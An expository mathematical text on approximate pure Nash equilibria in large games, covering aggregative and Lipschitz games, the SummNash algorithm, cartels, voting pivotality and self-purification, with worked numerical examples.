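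With a hundred drivers and two roads, at most one driver has to randomise. If 33 drivers take A, 66 take B and the last takes A with probability 1/3, the expected number on A is exactly a third of a hundred. None of the 99 drivers with a fixed route can expect to save time by switching. The last driver could save 1/300 on average by always taking B, as each driver could when all hundred randomise.

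Carmona (2004), in *On Purification of Nash Equilibria of Large Games*, pointed out that Rashid's theorem needs the payoff functions to be equicontinuous, a condition missing from its original statement. Equicontinuity means that a single bound on how much a small change in the inputs can change the payoff holds for every player in every game of the sequence. A common Lipschitz constant $L$ guarantees this, but continuity of each payoff function on its own does not.

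Carmona's counterexample has $n$ players and two actions. Half of the players want to match the majority of the others, and half want to avoid it. This game has no exact equilibrium in pure strategies. If the players split evenly between the two actions, for instance, each player who wants to match the majority finds slightly more of the others on the opposite action and could gain $1/(n-1)$ by switching. With a hundred players that gain is about 0.01, and it tends to zero as $n$ grows. Carmona therefore multiplies the payoffs, and with them $L$, by a factor that increases with $n$ fast enough to keep the gains large, even though each player's influence on the aggregate still shrinks. No profile in which most players use pure strategies is then close to an equilibrium, however large the population.

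Carmona considers a wider class of games, which Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 1984, where payoffs can depend on the whole distribution of the other players' choices. Carmona shows that, with finitely many actions and under the right continuity conditions, the theorem that exact pure equilibria exist in games with a continuum of players is equivalent to the theorem that approximate, nearly pure equilibria exist in large finite games.

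Green (1984), in *Continuum and Finite-Player Noncooperative Models of Competition*, worked in the opposite direction, from finite games to the continuum. He defined what it means for a sequence of finite games to converge to a continuum game, and gave conditions under which the limit of their equilibria is an equilibrium of the limit game.

### A market with n firms

A simple market shows what these limits can conceal. Each of $n$ firms chooses an output $x_i$ between 0 and 1, at a cost of 0.2 per unit. The price is $s = 1 - \bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is average output, and firm $i$ earns

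$$u_i(x_i, s) = x_i (s - 0.2).$$

One firm can change the price by at most $1/n$, so $\gamma = 1/n$. No firm makes more than one unit, so a change in the price changes its profit by at most the same amount, and $L = 1$.

A price-taking firm produces as much as it can if the price is above 0.2 and nothing if the price is below 0.2. At exactly 0.2, its profit is zero however much it produces. The market can therefore settle only at a price of 0.2 and an average output of 0.8.

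Let every firm produce 0.8, and suppose one firm considers producing $y$ instead. The price becomes $0.2 + (0.8 - y)/n$, so the firm's profit is

$$\frac{y(0.8 - y)}{n}.$$

This is largest at $y = 0.4$, so the most the firm can gain by deviating is $0.16/n$, which is below the general bound $L\gamma = 1/n$. The gain depends on how the firms divide production. If 80 of 100 firms made a full unit each and the others made nothing, the average would still be 0.8, but an active firm could gain $0.25/n$ by halving its output.

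Now suppose instead that every firm takes full account of its effect on the price. Given the others' outputs, firm $i$ maximises $x_i(0.8 - \bar{x})$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$0.8 - \bar{x} - \frac{x_i}{n} = 0.$$

The equation is the same for all firms, so all of them produce the same amount:

$$x_i = \frac{0.8\,n}{n+1}, \qquad \text{with profit} \qquad \frac{0.64\,n}{(n+1)^2}.$$

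With a hundred firms, each produces about 0.792 and the price is about 0.208. Both are close to their price-taking values and get closer as $n$ grows. Profits also tend to their price-taking level, which is zero.

| Firms | General bound | Actual gain from deviation | Profit in Nash equilibrium | Gain as a share of that profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.0529 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.0063 | 26% |
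| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00016 | 0.00064 | 25% |

The gain vanishes, but it is always at least a quarter of a firm's equilibrium profit. The general bound of $1/n$ is even less reassuring, because it exceeds that entire profit. Changing the currency would not change the ratio of gain to profit, since it would multiply both by the same factor.

The two amounts shrink together because both come from a firm's power over the price, which falls as competitors are added. For drivers, the amount at stake does not shrink as their number grows. A driver who randomises could save $1/(3n)$ on a trip that takes about two-thirds of a unit of time. With a hundred drivers that is half of one percent of the trip, and the percentage falls as more drivers are added.

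Even in the market, whether a gain is small depends on what it is compared with. A price-taking firm has sales of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, so with a hundred firms the gain of 0.0016 is one percent of its sales. A manager who looks at sales might reasonably ignore it, but an owner who lives off the profit probably should not. So $\varepsilon$ has to be judged against the stakes, and its tending to zero is reassuring only if the stakes shrink more slowly.

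### Firms that settle for nearly the best

Economists took the idea of an approximate equilibrium from Radner's (1980) study of such markets, *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*. Radner supposed that firms are satisfied to get close to their best responses. His $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is the $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium defined earlier, applied to firms' plans for the whole life of the industry. According to *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026), Radner wanted to model approximate rationality in large economic systems, especially markets with few sellers, where exact best responses may be unrealistic or analytically fragile.

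The fragility is easy to see in an industry with a known last period. In that period no firm has a reason to hold back output for the others' sake. Every firm can foresee this, so none has a reason to hold back in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. If firms optimise exactly and expect each other to do so at every stage, a cartel cannot form, however long the industry lasts.

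A small tolerance changes this. Suppose the hundred firms above agree to produce 0.4 each, which maximises their joint profit and earns each firm 0.16 per period. If any firm breaks the agreement, all of them produce their one-period Nash outputs from then on. Cheating is then most profitable in the last period, when no punishment can follow. A firm that produces a full unit in that period earns 0.394, which is 0.234 more than it would earn by keeping to the agreement. Averaged over an industry life of $T$ periods, the gain is $0.234/T$.

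With $T = 150$, that is just under 0.0016 per period. Firms that would tolerate the loss from price-taking in a single period would therefore also tolerate the loss from staying loyal to a cartel. The same $\varepsilon$ permits both perfect competition and collusion, so a tolerance large enough to justify one prediction may also justify others.

Radner's results depend on how the industry's lifetime compares with the number of firms. If the lifetime is long compared with the number of firms, there are $\varepsilon$-equilibria in which the cartel lasts for any given length of time. If the number of firms is large compared with the lifetime, all the $\varepsilon$-equilibria are close to the competitive outcome.

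The example shows the same pattern once we drop the limit of one unit per firm. The best way to cheat on the cartel is then to produce $0.2(n+1)$, and the gain is

$$\frac{0.04\,(n-1)^2}{n},$$

or roughly $0.04n$ when $n$ is large. The more firms there are, the larger the market that a cheat can take over. Averaged over $T$ periods, the temptation is about $0.04n/T$, which is small only if $T$ is large compared with $n$. With a hundred firms, the industry would have to last about 2,450 periods before the average gain fell to 0.0016.

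This cartel also depends on the other firms noticing when one of them cheats. A firm that raises its output from 0.4 to 1 lowers the price from 0.6 to 0.594, and an ordinary fluctuation in demand could easily hide such a change. Green proves in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* that firms in a market with many participants are generally not visible enough to sustain collusion of this kind, unless information is extraordinarily precise. Being small therefore weakens a firm's hold on the price and, in repeated play, also makes its behaviour hard for others to observe and punish.

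### When prices jump

In the $n$-firm market, the price is assumed to be a smooth function of average output. In an exchange economy, where people trade goods they already own, prices emerge from what everyone offers and demands. Stating one's demand honestly is generally not a best response to what the others demand, because a consumer can gain by misstating it to influence the price. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) asked whether this gain vanishes as the number of consumers grows, in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*.

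They prove that it does in two cases. In the first, the economy grows by adding more and more exact copies of each original consumer. In the second, the growing economies approach a limit at which equilibrium prices respond continuously to small changes in the economy. Johansen (1977), in *Price-Taking Behavior*, compares this defence of price-taking with others and argues that the defences complement each other.

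Outside these two cases, one small trader may be able to change the price a lot. Suppose 100 farmers each have two tonnes of grain and value each unsold tonne at 1. Buyers want 199.5 tonnes in total and will pay up to 3 per tonne. If the farmers offer all 200 tonnes, supply slightly exceeds demand, and competition drives the price down to 1. Each farmer ends up with grain or money worth 2.

If one farmer holds back a tonne, only 199 tonnes are on offer, and competition among buyers raises the price to 3. The farmer receives 3 for the tonne sold and keeps another worth 1. The total is 4, double the earlier total of 2.

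A bigger market need not remove this gain. With a million farmers and buyers who want half a tonne less than the total supply, one farmer can triple the price by withholding one tonne. The farmer's influence on average supply is one millionth of a tonne, so $\gamma$ is tiny. But the price jumps from 1 to 3 as supply passes the point where it equals demand, so no Lipschitz constant exists near that point. Lemma 2, which bounds the gain by $L\gamma$ when everyone responds exactly to the aggregate, therefore does not apply.

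Replication removes the gain. Four copies of the original market together have 400 farmers with 800 tonnes and buyers who want 798. The surplus is two tonnes, which is each farmer's entire harvest. A farmer would have to withhold all of it to eliminate the surplus, and would then have nothing left to sell at the higher price.

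## 2002: finding an approximate equilibrium with a single aggregate

Rashid's theorem is little help in finding an approximate equilibrium, because its proof starts from an exact mixed equilibrium, which may itself be hard to compute. In 2002, Kearns and Mansour gave a practical method for games with a single aggregate. Their algorithm, SummNash, finds an approximate equilibrium in which no player randomises. Its running time is polynomial in the number of players, whereas checking every profile would take exponential time.

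Kearns and Mansour call the games they study summarization games. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and the aggregate is a single number between 0 and 1. Some players may affect the aggregate more than others, and it need not be a sum of their contributions. The class is therefore wider than the single-resource case of the congestion games that Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973, where only the number of users matters. The algorithm needs small influence, smooth payoffs, and a way to compute the aggregate and the payoffs for any given input. Kearns and Mansour describe it for two actions, but the proof below works for any number of actions.

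### The steps of SummNash

The algorithm tries forecasts of the aggregate, one for each small part of its range, and compares each forecast with the aggregate it would produce.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width $\alpha$. Interval $k$ runs from $k\alpha$ up to, but not including, $(k+1)\alpha$, except that the last interval includes 1.
2. For each interval, find every player's aggregative best response to the left endpoint $k\alpha$, breaking ties by any fixed rule. Call the resulting profile $b^k$.
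3. Compute the aggregate that this profile produces, $V_k = S(b^k)$.
4. If some $V_k$ lies in interval $k$, output $b^k$ and stop.
5. Otherwise, find two neighbouring intervals with $V_{k-1} \ge k\alpha > V_k$. Starting from $b^{k-1}$, switch players one at a time to their actions in $b^k$, and output the profile whose aggregate comes closest to $k\alpha$.

On a graph of $V$ against the forecast, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. Since $V$ is constant within each interval, its graph consists of flat segments. Either one of these segments crosses the diagonal (a horizontal crossing), or the graph jumps over the diagonal between two segments (a vertical crossing). The game with two roads has a vertical crossing at one third.

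The algorithm's printed summary contains an error. Its test accepts any profile on the walk from $b^{k-1}$ to $b^k$ whose aggregate is within $L$ of $k\alpha$, but the proof requires a distance of at most $\gamma$. If $L$ is 1 or more, the printed test accepts every profile.

### Proof of the guarantee

Suppose there is no horizontal crossing. The aggregate cannot be negative, so $V_0$ must lie above interval 0. It cannot exceed 1 either, so for the last interval $V$ must lie below. Now take the first $k$ for which $V_k$ lies below its interval. Then $V_{k-1}$ lies above its own interval, and so

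$$V_{k-1} \ge k\alpha > V_k.$$

This is a vertical crossing, so one of the two cases always occurs.

At a horizontal crossing, every player responds exactly to the forecast $k\alpha$, and the true aggregate lies in the same interval, so the forecast is off by at most $\alpha$. Setting $\eta = 0$ in the earlier formula for responses to a forecast, $\eta + 2L\alpha + L\gamma$, shows that $b^k$ is a $(2L\alpha + L\gamma)$-Nash equilibrium.

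At a vertical crossing, the walk begins at a profile whose aggregate is at least $k\alpha$ and ends at one whose aggregate is below $k\alpha$. Each switch changes the aggregate by at most $\gamma$, so the walk cannot get past $k\alpha$ without reaching some profile $x$ with

$$|S(x) - k\alpha| \le \gamma.$$

Every player in $x$ is using an action from one end of the walk or the other. That action is an exact aggregative best response either to $k\alpha$ or to $(k-1)\alpha$. The first of these values is within $\gamma$ of the true aggregate $S(x)$ and the second is within $\gamma + \alpha$. Treating both as forecasts with an error of at most $\gamma + \alpha$, the same formula gives a possible gain of at most

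$$2L(\gamma + \alpha) + L\gamma = 3L\gamma + 2L\alpha.$$

Kearns and Mansour proved that setting $\alpha = \varepsilon/(2L)$ makes the output a $(3L\gamma + \varepsilon)$-Nash equilibrium. Two of the three $L\gamma$ terms come from missing the target value by up to $\gamma$, and the third comes from players ignoring their own effect on the aggregate.

This proof is shorter than the original because it uses the lemmas that Cummings and colleagues stated later. Kearns and Mansour replace each payoff function with a step function and track the resulting errors, so they set $\alpha = \varepsilon/(8L)$ and use four times as many intervals. The guarantee can also be slightly better than they state. The two profiles on either side of $k\alpha$ have aggregates at most $\gamma$ apart, so the closer one is within $\gamma/2$ of $k\alpha$, and choosing it reduces $3L\gamma$ to $2L\gamma$.

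With two actions, the algorithm evaluates about $4nL/\varepsilon$ payoffs. Bisection can avoid most of this work. If $V$ is above the diagonal at one interval and below it at another, there is a crossing between them, and testing the middle interval halves the range to search. Searching a thousand intervals then takes about ten tests. More computation can make $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily small, but it cannot reduce the $L\gamma$ terms, which depend on the game.

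### Why nobody has to randomise

The usual proofs of Nash's theorem rely on convexity, which means that any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. This condition holds when players can use mixed strategies, but it can fail when each player must choose a single action and cannot mix two.

SummNash does not need convexity because the only players it has to divide between actions are nearly indifferent between them. A player whose action differs between $b^{k-1}$ and $b^k$ prefers one action at a forecast of $(k-1)\alpha$ and another at $k\alpha$. Payoffs change little between two such close forecasts, so the player must be nearly indifferent between the two actions. Every other player has the same action in both profiles and keeps it throughout the walk. The algorithm therefore only has to find how many players to switch, and dividing players between actions replaces the mixing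 that a single player would otherwise have to do.

Payoffs may rise with the aggregate, fall with it, or do both. The aggregate may go up and down during the walk, and the guarantee holds whatever order the players switch in. But $V$ may cross the diagonal in several places, and SummNash does not search for the crossing that is best for the players.

The argument depends on a single aggregate because a single number must pass close to a target to get from above it to below it. With two aggregates, a walk may bring one to its target while the other is far from its own. Cummings and colleagues later used a different method for several aggregates.

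### A hundred people and one event

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, described a problem in which a hundred people decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them come. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because they all go if they expect few people and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

SummNash requires payoffs that change smoothly with attendance. Suppose that attending has a payoff of $(1.6 - s)/2$ when a share $s$ attends, and that staying home has a payoff of 0.5. Then $L = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.01$. The two options are equally good when $s = 0.6$.

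When all hundred people make the same choice, any one of them would gain by switching. If all attend, each receives 0.3 and could get 0.5 by staying home. If nobody attends, each receives 0.5, and a person who went alone would receive 0.795.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$ and anyone who is indifferent stays home. All hundred people attend if the forecast is below 0.6, so $V = 1$, and nobody attends if it is 0.6 or higher, so $V = 0$. The graph jumps over the diagonal at 0.6. The walk starts with everyone attending, and people switch to staying home one by one until 60 are left.

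| People attending | Payoff from attending | Largest gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.510 | 0.005, for someone at home |
| 59 | 0.505 | none |
| 60 | 0.500 | none |
| 61 | 0.495 | 0.005, for someone attending |

The general guarantee is that nobody can gain more than $3L\gamma + \varepsilon = 0.025$ by deviating from this profile, but here nobody can gain at all. If the algorithm had stopped one person earlier, an attender could have gained 0.005.

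If tastes differ, the graph may cross the diagonal horizontally. Suppose the payoffs from staying home are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, instead of all being 0.5. At a forecast of 0.5, the payoff from attending is 0.55. Half the people would get less than that at home, so 50 attend and the forecast is correct. SummNash outputs this profile without any walk.

With identical people, there are about $10^{28}$ ways to choose which 60 attend. SummNash picks one based on the order in which it switches people, and someone then has to tell each person what to do. In Arthur's simulation, each person instead decided alone, using whichever of their several rules had predicted attendance most accurately so far. Average attendance settled at 60, but weekly attendance kept fluctuating. Kearns and Mansour also give a learning rule that lets players approach an equilibrium on their own, and Cummings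 and colleagues give a version of the computation that protects the privacy of players' preferences.

### Voting under majority rule

Kearns and Mansour's leading example is an election. When the aggregate is the vote share, $\gamma = 1/n$. If payoffs change smoothly with the share, as they roughly do when a parliament allots seats in proportion to votes, then $L$ stays fixed as the electorate grows, and the guarantee improves.

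Under majority rule, however, payoffs depend on whether the vote share is above or below one half. A single vote may then change someone's payoff by a fixed amount $B$ while changing the share by only $1/n$. This requires $L \ge nB$, so $L\gamma$ is at least $B$ however many people vote. Using the election result as the aggregate instead of the vote share does not help, because $L$ falls to $B$ but $\gamma$ rises to 1.

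This problem can affect SummNash's output. Suppose 10,000 people vote on a motion that needs more than half the votes. Five thousand of them care only about voting yes and always do so. Each of the others receives 0.9 if the motion passes, plus 0.1 for voting no, perhaps because their party opposes the motion. If the people in this second group treat the result as fixed, they all vote no. So $V$ is one half for every forecast, its graph is a horizontal line that crosses the diagonal at one half, and SummNash outputs an even split. The motion fails and each person in the second group receives 0.1. But any one of them could have passed the motion by voting yes and received 0.9, a gain of 0.8, even though every player's action is an exact aggregative best response.

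This example needs an exact tie. A voter who cannot see the other votes has to consider how likely a tie is. Suppose 10,000 others each vote by tossing a fair coin. Cerf (2024), in *The pivotal set of a Boolean function*, gives the approximation

$$P(\text{tie}) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}},$$

which is about 0.008 for $n = 10{,}000$. By voting yes, a reluctant opponent would now gain about 0.007 on average through the result and lose 0.1 directly, so voting no is a best response after all.

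When votes are random, each voter's influence is therefore small again, but it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A chance of 0.008 is eighty times as large as $1/n$, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many voters. Fair coins are close to the worst case, though. If each of the others votes yes with probability 0.55, the chance of a tie falls to about $10^{-24}$.

This helps only if the uncertainty is real. SummNash outputs definite actions, and if voters know those actions produce a tie, each knows that one vote decides the result.

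### How many players can be pivotal

A voter is pivotal if changing that one vote would change the result. When votes are fair coin flips, majority rule makes the average voter pivotal at least as often as any other rule under which an extra yes vote can never turn a yes result into a no.

To see why, record each vote as $x_i = +1$ for yes or $-1$ for no, and record the result $r$ in the same way. When voter $i$ is not pivotal, the result is the same for either vote, so $x_i r$ averages out to zero. When voter $i$ is pivotal, the result follows the vote, so $x_i r = 1$. The chance that voter $i$ is pivotal is therefore the average of $x_i r$, and adding over all voters gives

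$$\text{expected number of pivotal voters} = E\!\left[r \sum_i x_i\right].$$

The right-hand side is the average number of voters who agree with the result minus the average number who disagree. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) interprets the total in this way and notes that majority rule maximises it, since no rule can do better than to side with the larger group every time. For majority rule the total is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, or roughly 80 voters out of 10,000. Most of the time there are no pivotal voters, but when the vote is close enough there are thousands at once. Cerf traces the result to Ehud Friedgut and Gil Kalai.

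In *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* (1996; journal version 2000), Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky extended the analysis to players with any number of possible signals. They too found that influence is greatest under simple majority rule, with signals that all follow the same distribution. They also bounded the number of players who can change the probability of an outcome by more than a threshold $\theta$, and this bound does not depend on population size.

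A short proof for fair coins comes from Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues (2008), in *The Player's Effect*. Let $f$ be any quantity between $-1$ and 1 that depends on the players' coin tosses, and suppose $k$ players can each change its expected value by more than $\theta$. Record each of their tosses as $+1$ on the side that makes $f$ larger on average, and $-1$ on the other. The average of $f$ times one toss is then more than $\theta/2$, so the average of $f$ times the sum of the tosses is more than $k\theta/2$. But $f$ never exceeds 1 in size, and the sum of $k$ independent tosses has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k}$, so this average cannot exceed $\sqrt{k}$. It follows that

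$$\frac{k\theta}{2} < \sqrt{k}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad k < \frac{4}{\theta^2}.$$

With $\theta = 0.01$, fewer than 40,000 players can have that much effect, even in a population of a billion.

A bound on the number of influential players is weaker than a bound on every player's influence, because it can hold even when one player alone determines the result. It therefore fits the looser definition of approximate equilibrium, which lets a small fraction of players have large gains from deviating, better than the strict definition that Lemma 2 uses.

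Gradwohl and colleagues also distinguish a player's chance of being pivotal from how much the player can change the expected result. Suppose a motion passes if the number of yes votes is odd. Every voter is then always pivotal, but if the others toss fair coins, no voter can make the motion more likely to pass, because no voter knows which vote would help. A player who must choose before seeing the other votes can gain only by changing the expected result.

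These bounds need some independence among the players. If everyone copies the same coin toss, each vote predicts the result perfectly and the bounds fail. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that pairwise independence is enough, with a somewhat larger constant. Becker (2011), in *On the Number of alpha-Pivotal Players*, strengthens their bound by decomposing the variance of the outcome. Each influential player accounts for a separate part of this variance, which limits how many such players there can be.

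### When only an exact equilibrium will do

SummNash computes an approximate equilibrium. Deciding whether an exact pure-strategy equilibrium exists can be much harder. In *Pure Nash Equilibrium and Strong Nash Equilibrium Computation in Additive Aggregate Games*, Soundy, Irfan and Chan (2025) study games in which the aggregate is the sum of the players' contributions, each a list of whole numbers. They prove that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. It remains NP-complete even when each player has only two actions, the aggregate has a fixed number of components and each payoff function takes only two values.

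This does not contradict Kearns and Mansour's result. A payoff that takes only two values must jump from one to the other, so $L\gamma$ may be as large as the payoffs themselves, which makes SummNash's guarantee vacuous. Exact equilibria are also hard to find because the players' contributions must add up to exactly the aggregate they respond to. Even deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total is NP-complete.

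Soundy and colleagues avoid this problem when the aggregate has few possible values. Their algorithm takes each value $y$ in turn and finds the actions that would be exact best responses if the aggregate were $y$. Because contributions add up, it can compute the aggregate after a player switches actions by subtracting the old contribution and adding the new one, so it makes no $L\gamma$ error. It then checks whether the players can produce the total $y$ using only those actions, by building up the possible totals one player at a time. Its running time is polynomial in the number of possible values.

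In the attendance example, the number attending has only 101 possible values. At 61, the only best response is to stay home, which would make the total zero. At 58, the only best response is to attend, which would make it 100. Both actions are best responses at 59 and at 60, so these are the two exact equilibrium totals. *Pure and Strong Nash Equilibrium Computation in Compactly Representable Aggregate Games* (2025), a fuller paper by Soundy and colleagues, adds an approximation algorithm for a special type of additive game.

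### Groups that switch together

A Nash equilibrium, exact or approximate, limits only what a player can gain by switching alone. Suppose 10,000 people can each contribute to a common project. Everyone receives 0.9 times the share of people who contribute, and those who don't contribute receive another 0.1. One person's contribution raises the share by $1/10{,}000$, so that person gains 0.00009 and gives up 0.1. Nobody contributes, and everyone receives 0.1. This is an exact Nash equilibrium, but if 2,000 people contributed together, each of them would receive 0.18, and if everyone contributed, each would receive 0.9.

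Payoffs here are smooth and individual influence is tiny. The trouble is that influence adds up. If $k$ players switch one after another, each changes the aggregate by at most $\gamma$, so together they can change it by as much as $k\gamma$. The proof of Lemma 2 carries over with $k\gamma$ in place of $\gamma$. If everyone is playing an $\eta$-aggregative best response to $S(x)$, then no member of the group can gain more than

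$$\eta + Lk\gamma.$$

This bound is still useful for a pair or a small committee in a large population. If the group is a fixed fraction of the population, the bound does not shrink as the population grows, because $k$ grows as fast as $1/\gamma$ when $\gamma = 1/n$.

A strong Nash equilibrium rules out such agreements, because no group can switch together in a way that benefits all its members. This condition is much harder to work with. Soundy and colleagues show that in additive aggregate games, even checking whether a given profile satisfies it is co-NP-complete. Naming a group and its plan is enough to prove that a profile fails, but nobody knows a quick general way to rule out every plan of every group. Deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, which theorists believe is harder still, since it involves searching for a profile and then ruling out every group's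 plans against it. In anonymous games, by contrast, the check takes only polynomial time and the existence question is NP-complete. Soundy and colleagues can also check a profile quickly in additive games if the aggregate has few possible values.

Randomness offers less protection against groups than against individuals. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that, after setting aside a limited number of players, no small group among the rest is likely to have much effect. The number set aside depends on the size of the group, not the size of the population. But their theorem assumes that the members choose independently, so that their votes partly cancel out. Members who coordinate can all vote the same way. If 10,000 people toss fair coins to decide their votes, the number of yes votes has a standard deviation of 50, and a bloc of 100 other voters decides the result whenever that number is within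 about 50 of 5,000. This happens about 68% of the time, although the bloc has less than 1% of the votes.

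## 2004 to 2022: how small influence must be without a common aggregate

SummNash computes an action for each player. Kalai (2004), in *Large Robust Games*, showed that in many large games the players can instead draw their actions at random from any mixed equilibrium, and the drawn actions will usually form an approximate pure equilibrium. Kalai called this self-purification.

A 2002 draft of Kalai's paper has an example in which people choose between two computers, I and M. Each person is equally likely to prefer I or M, and their preference is private. A person gets 0.1 for choosing the computer they prefer, plus 0.9 times the share of the others who make the same choice. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the computer they prefer, because each person expects half of the others to choose each computer.

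Someone who chose M will regret it only if more than 5/9 of the others chose I. With a hundred others, a split uneven enough to cause regret, in either direction, occurs about 27% of the time. With a thousand others it occurs less than once in 2,000 times, and with ten thousand practically never. The randomness here comes from people's tastes, but random choices of action have the same effect.

An earlier draft, *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games* (Kalai, 2001), shows that for a given $\varepsilon$ and a given family of games, there are constants $A$ and $B < 1$ that bound the chance of the realised actions not being an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. This chance is at most $AB^n$ in every equilibrium of every game in the family with $n$ players. Since almost nobody wants to change their action even after seeing everyone else's, the equilibrium also approximately survives if people move one after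 another, talk beforehand or may revise their choices.

The theorem requires that each player's payoff depend on the other players only through the proportions who have each taste and take each action, and that it change continuously with those proportions. Kalai gives an example of what can happen without these conditions. One expert buys whichever of two computers they like, and everyone else gets 1 for matching the expert and 0 otherwise. The others cannot see what the expert buys, so it is an equilibrium for each of them to toss a coin. Once they see the expert's choice, about half regret their own, however many players there are.

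The random draws also have to be independent. *Large Games*, a review of this literature by Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), describes an evening when a television programme is equally likely to be good or bad. Two thirds of the population know which it is and go out only if it is bad. Each person in the uninformed third gets 0.5 for staying home, or 1 minus the share of others who are out for going out. In equilibrium half of the uninformed go out, so the share of people out is about 1/6 or 5/6, and never close to its average of one half. Either way, many of the uninformed could have gained about 1/3 by doing the opposite.

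### Why random play is predictable

Kalai's proof uses the fact that proportions in a large random sample stay close to their expected values. A more general fact also applies to payoffs that do not depend on proportions. Let $F$ be a number that depends on $n$ independent random choices, and suppose that changing any one choice changes $F$ by at most $\delta$. Changing all of them could change $F$ by as much as $n\delta$, but random choices rarely all move $F in the same direction.

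To see how far $F$ is likely to stray, imagine learning the choices one at a time and updating the expected value of $F$ after each. No update is larger than $\delta$, and the updates average out to zero. They therefore behave like the steps of a random walk, which typically ends up about $\sqrt{n}$ steps from its starting point, and not $n$ steps. Azrieli and Shmaya use this inequality:

$$P\big(|F - E[F]| \ge r\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2n\delta^2}\right).$$

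With 10,000 choices and $\delta = 1/10{,}000$, the chance that $F$ is 0.05 or more from its mean is below one in 100,000. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. It holds for any function that each choice affects only slightly, so each player's payoff can depend on the other players' choices in a different way.

### A theorem for Lipschitz games

A game is a Lipschitz game with constant $\delta$ if one player's switch changes any other player's payoff by at most $\delta$. Aggregative games are Lipschitz with $\delta$ at most $L\gamma$, but a Lipschitz game need not have a common aggregate. For example, each player might care only about what their own friends do. Deb and Kalai extended self-purification to games of this kind, and Azrieli and Shmaya worked out how small $\delta$ has to be.

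*Theorem.* A game with $n$ players and at most $m$ actions each has a pure $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium if

$$\delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{8n\log(2mn)}},$$

where the logarithm is natural.

*Proof.* By Nash's theorem, the game has a mixed equilibrium. Let $U_i(h)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff from action $h$ when the others play it, and let $x$ be a profile drawn at random from it. The payoff $u_i(h, x_{-i})$ depends on $n-1$ independent choices, each with an effect of at most $\delta$. The concentration inequality with $r = \varepsilon/2$ gives

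$$P\big(|u_i(h, x_{-i}) - U_i(h)| > \varepsilon/2\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8(n-1)\delta^2}\right) < \frac{1}{mn}.$$

There are at most $mn$ pairs of a player and an action, so the chance that this happens for any of them is below one. The players can therefore draw at least one profile $x$ in which every payoff, including the payoff from every possible switch, is within $\varepsilon/2$ of its expected value. For this profile and every alternative $a$,

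$$
\begin{aligned}
u_i(a, x_{-i}) &\le U_i(a) + \varepsilon/2 && \text{because } x \text{ is such a profile,}\\
&\le U_i(x_i) + \varepsilon/2 && \text{because players only draw actions that are best responses,}\\
&\le u_i(x_i, x_{-i}) + \varepsilon && \text{because } x \text{ is such a profile.}
\end{aligned}
$$

So no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching alone.

With 10,000 players, two actions and $\delta = 1/n$, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable profile exists for $\varepsilon \approx 0.092$. If $\varepsilon$ is raised slightly to 0.11, the same calculation shows that the players draw an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium at least 99% of the time.

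In an aggregative game with $L = 1$ and $\gamma = 1/n$, a player who ignores their own influence loses only 0.0001, about a thousandth of the 0.092. The rest allows for the random choices of the 9,999 other players. A sharper form of the concentration inequality, due to Colin McDiarmid, would halve this allowance, but the factor of $\sqrt{n}$ would remain.

Azrieli and Shmaya also note that an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium trivially exists when $\delta = \varepsilon/2n$. Suppose every player switches from an arbitrary profile to a best response to it. The others' switches change the payoff from each of a player's actions by at most $(n-1)\delta$, so the player loses less than $2n\delta = \varepsilon$ by not responding to the new profile. This is the rule under which all hundred drivers took the same road, and it works only if the whole population together has little effect on any player. With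 $\delta = 1/n$ it guarantees only $\varepsilon = 2$, which every profile satisfies if payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

When people care about what their friends do, the theorem falls between these extremes. Suppose a person's payoff depends, with slope one, on the share of their $k$ friends who take some action. Then $\delta = 1/k$, and for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in a population of a million with two actions, the theorem requires each person to have about 110,000 friends. The required share of the population falls as the population grows, from 92% with 10,000 people to 11% with a million.

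### Only payoff differences matter

A player chooses between two actions by comparing their payoffs, so raising or lowering both equally doesn't affect the choice. Suppose a factory owner can install a filter that is worth 0.5 to every driver in town, whichever road they take. Then $\delta$ is at least 0.5, although the filter doesn't affect which road anyone takes.

Azrieli and Shmaya therefore replace $\delta$ with the most that one player's switch can change the difference in payoff between two of another player's actions. This number is at most $2\delta$ and may be far smaller. To prove that the theorem still holds with this replacement, they subtract the payoff of a fixed reference action, against the same opponents' actions, from each of a player's payoffs. This does not change any player's gain from deviating, and the theorem then applies to the new payoffs.

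### A board of lamps with no pure equilibrium

A better proof could not remove the factor $\sqrt{n}$. Azrieli and Shmaya prove that for every large even $n$ there is a two-action game with $\delta = 60/\sqrt{n}$ and payoffs between $-1$ and 1 that has no pure $\tfrac13$-equilibrium.

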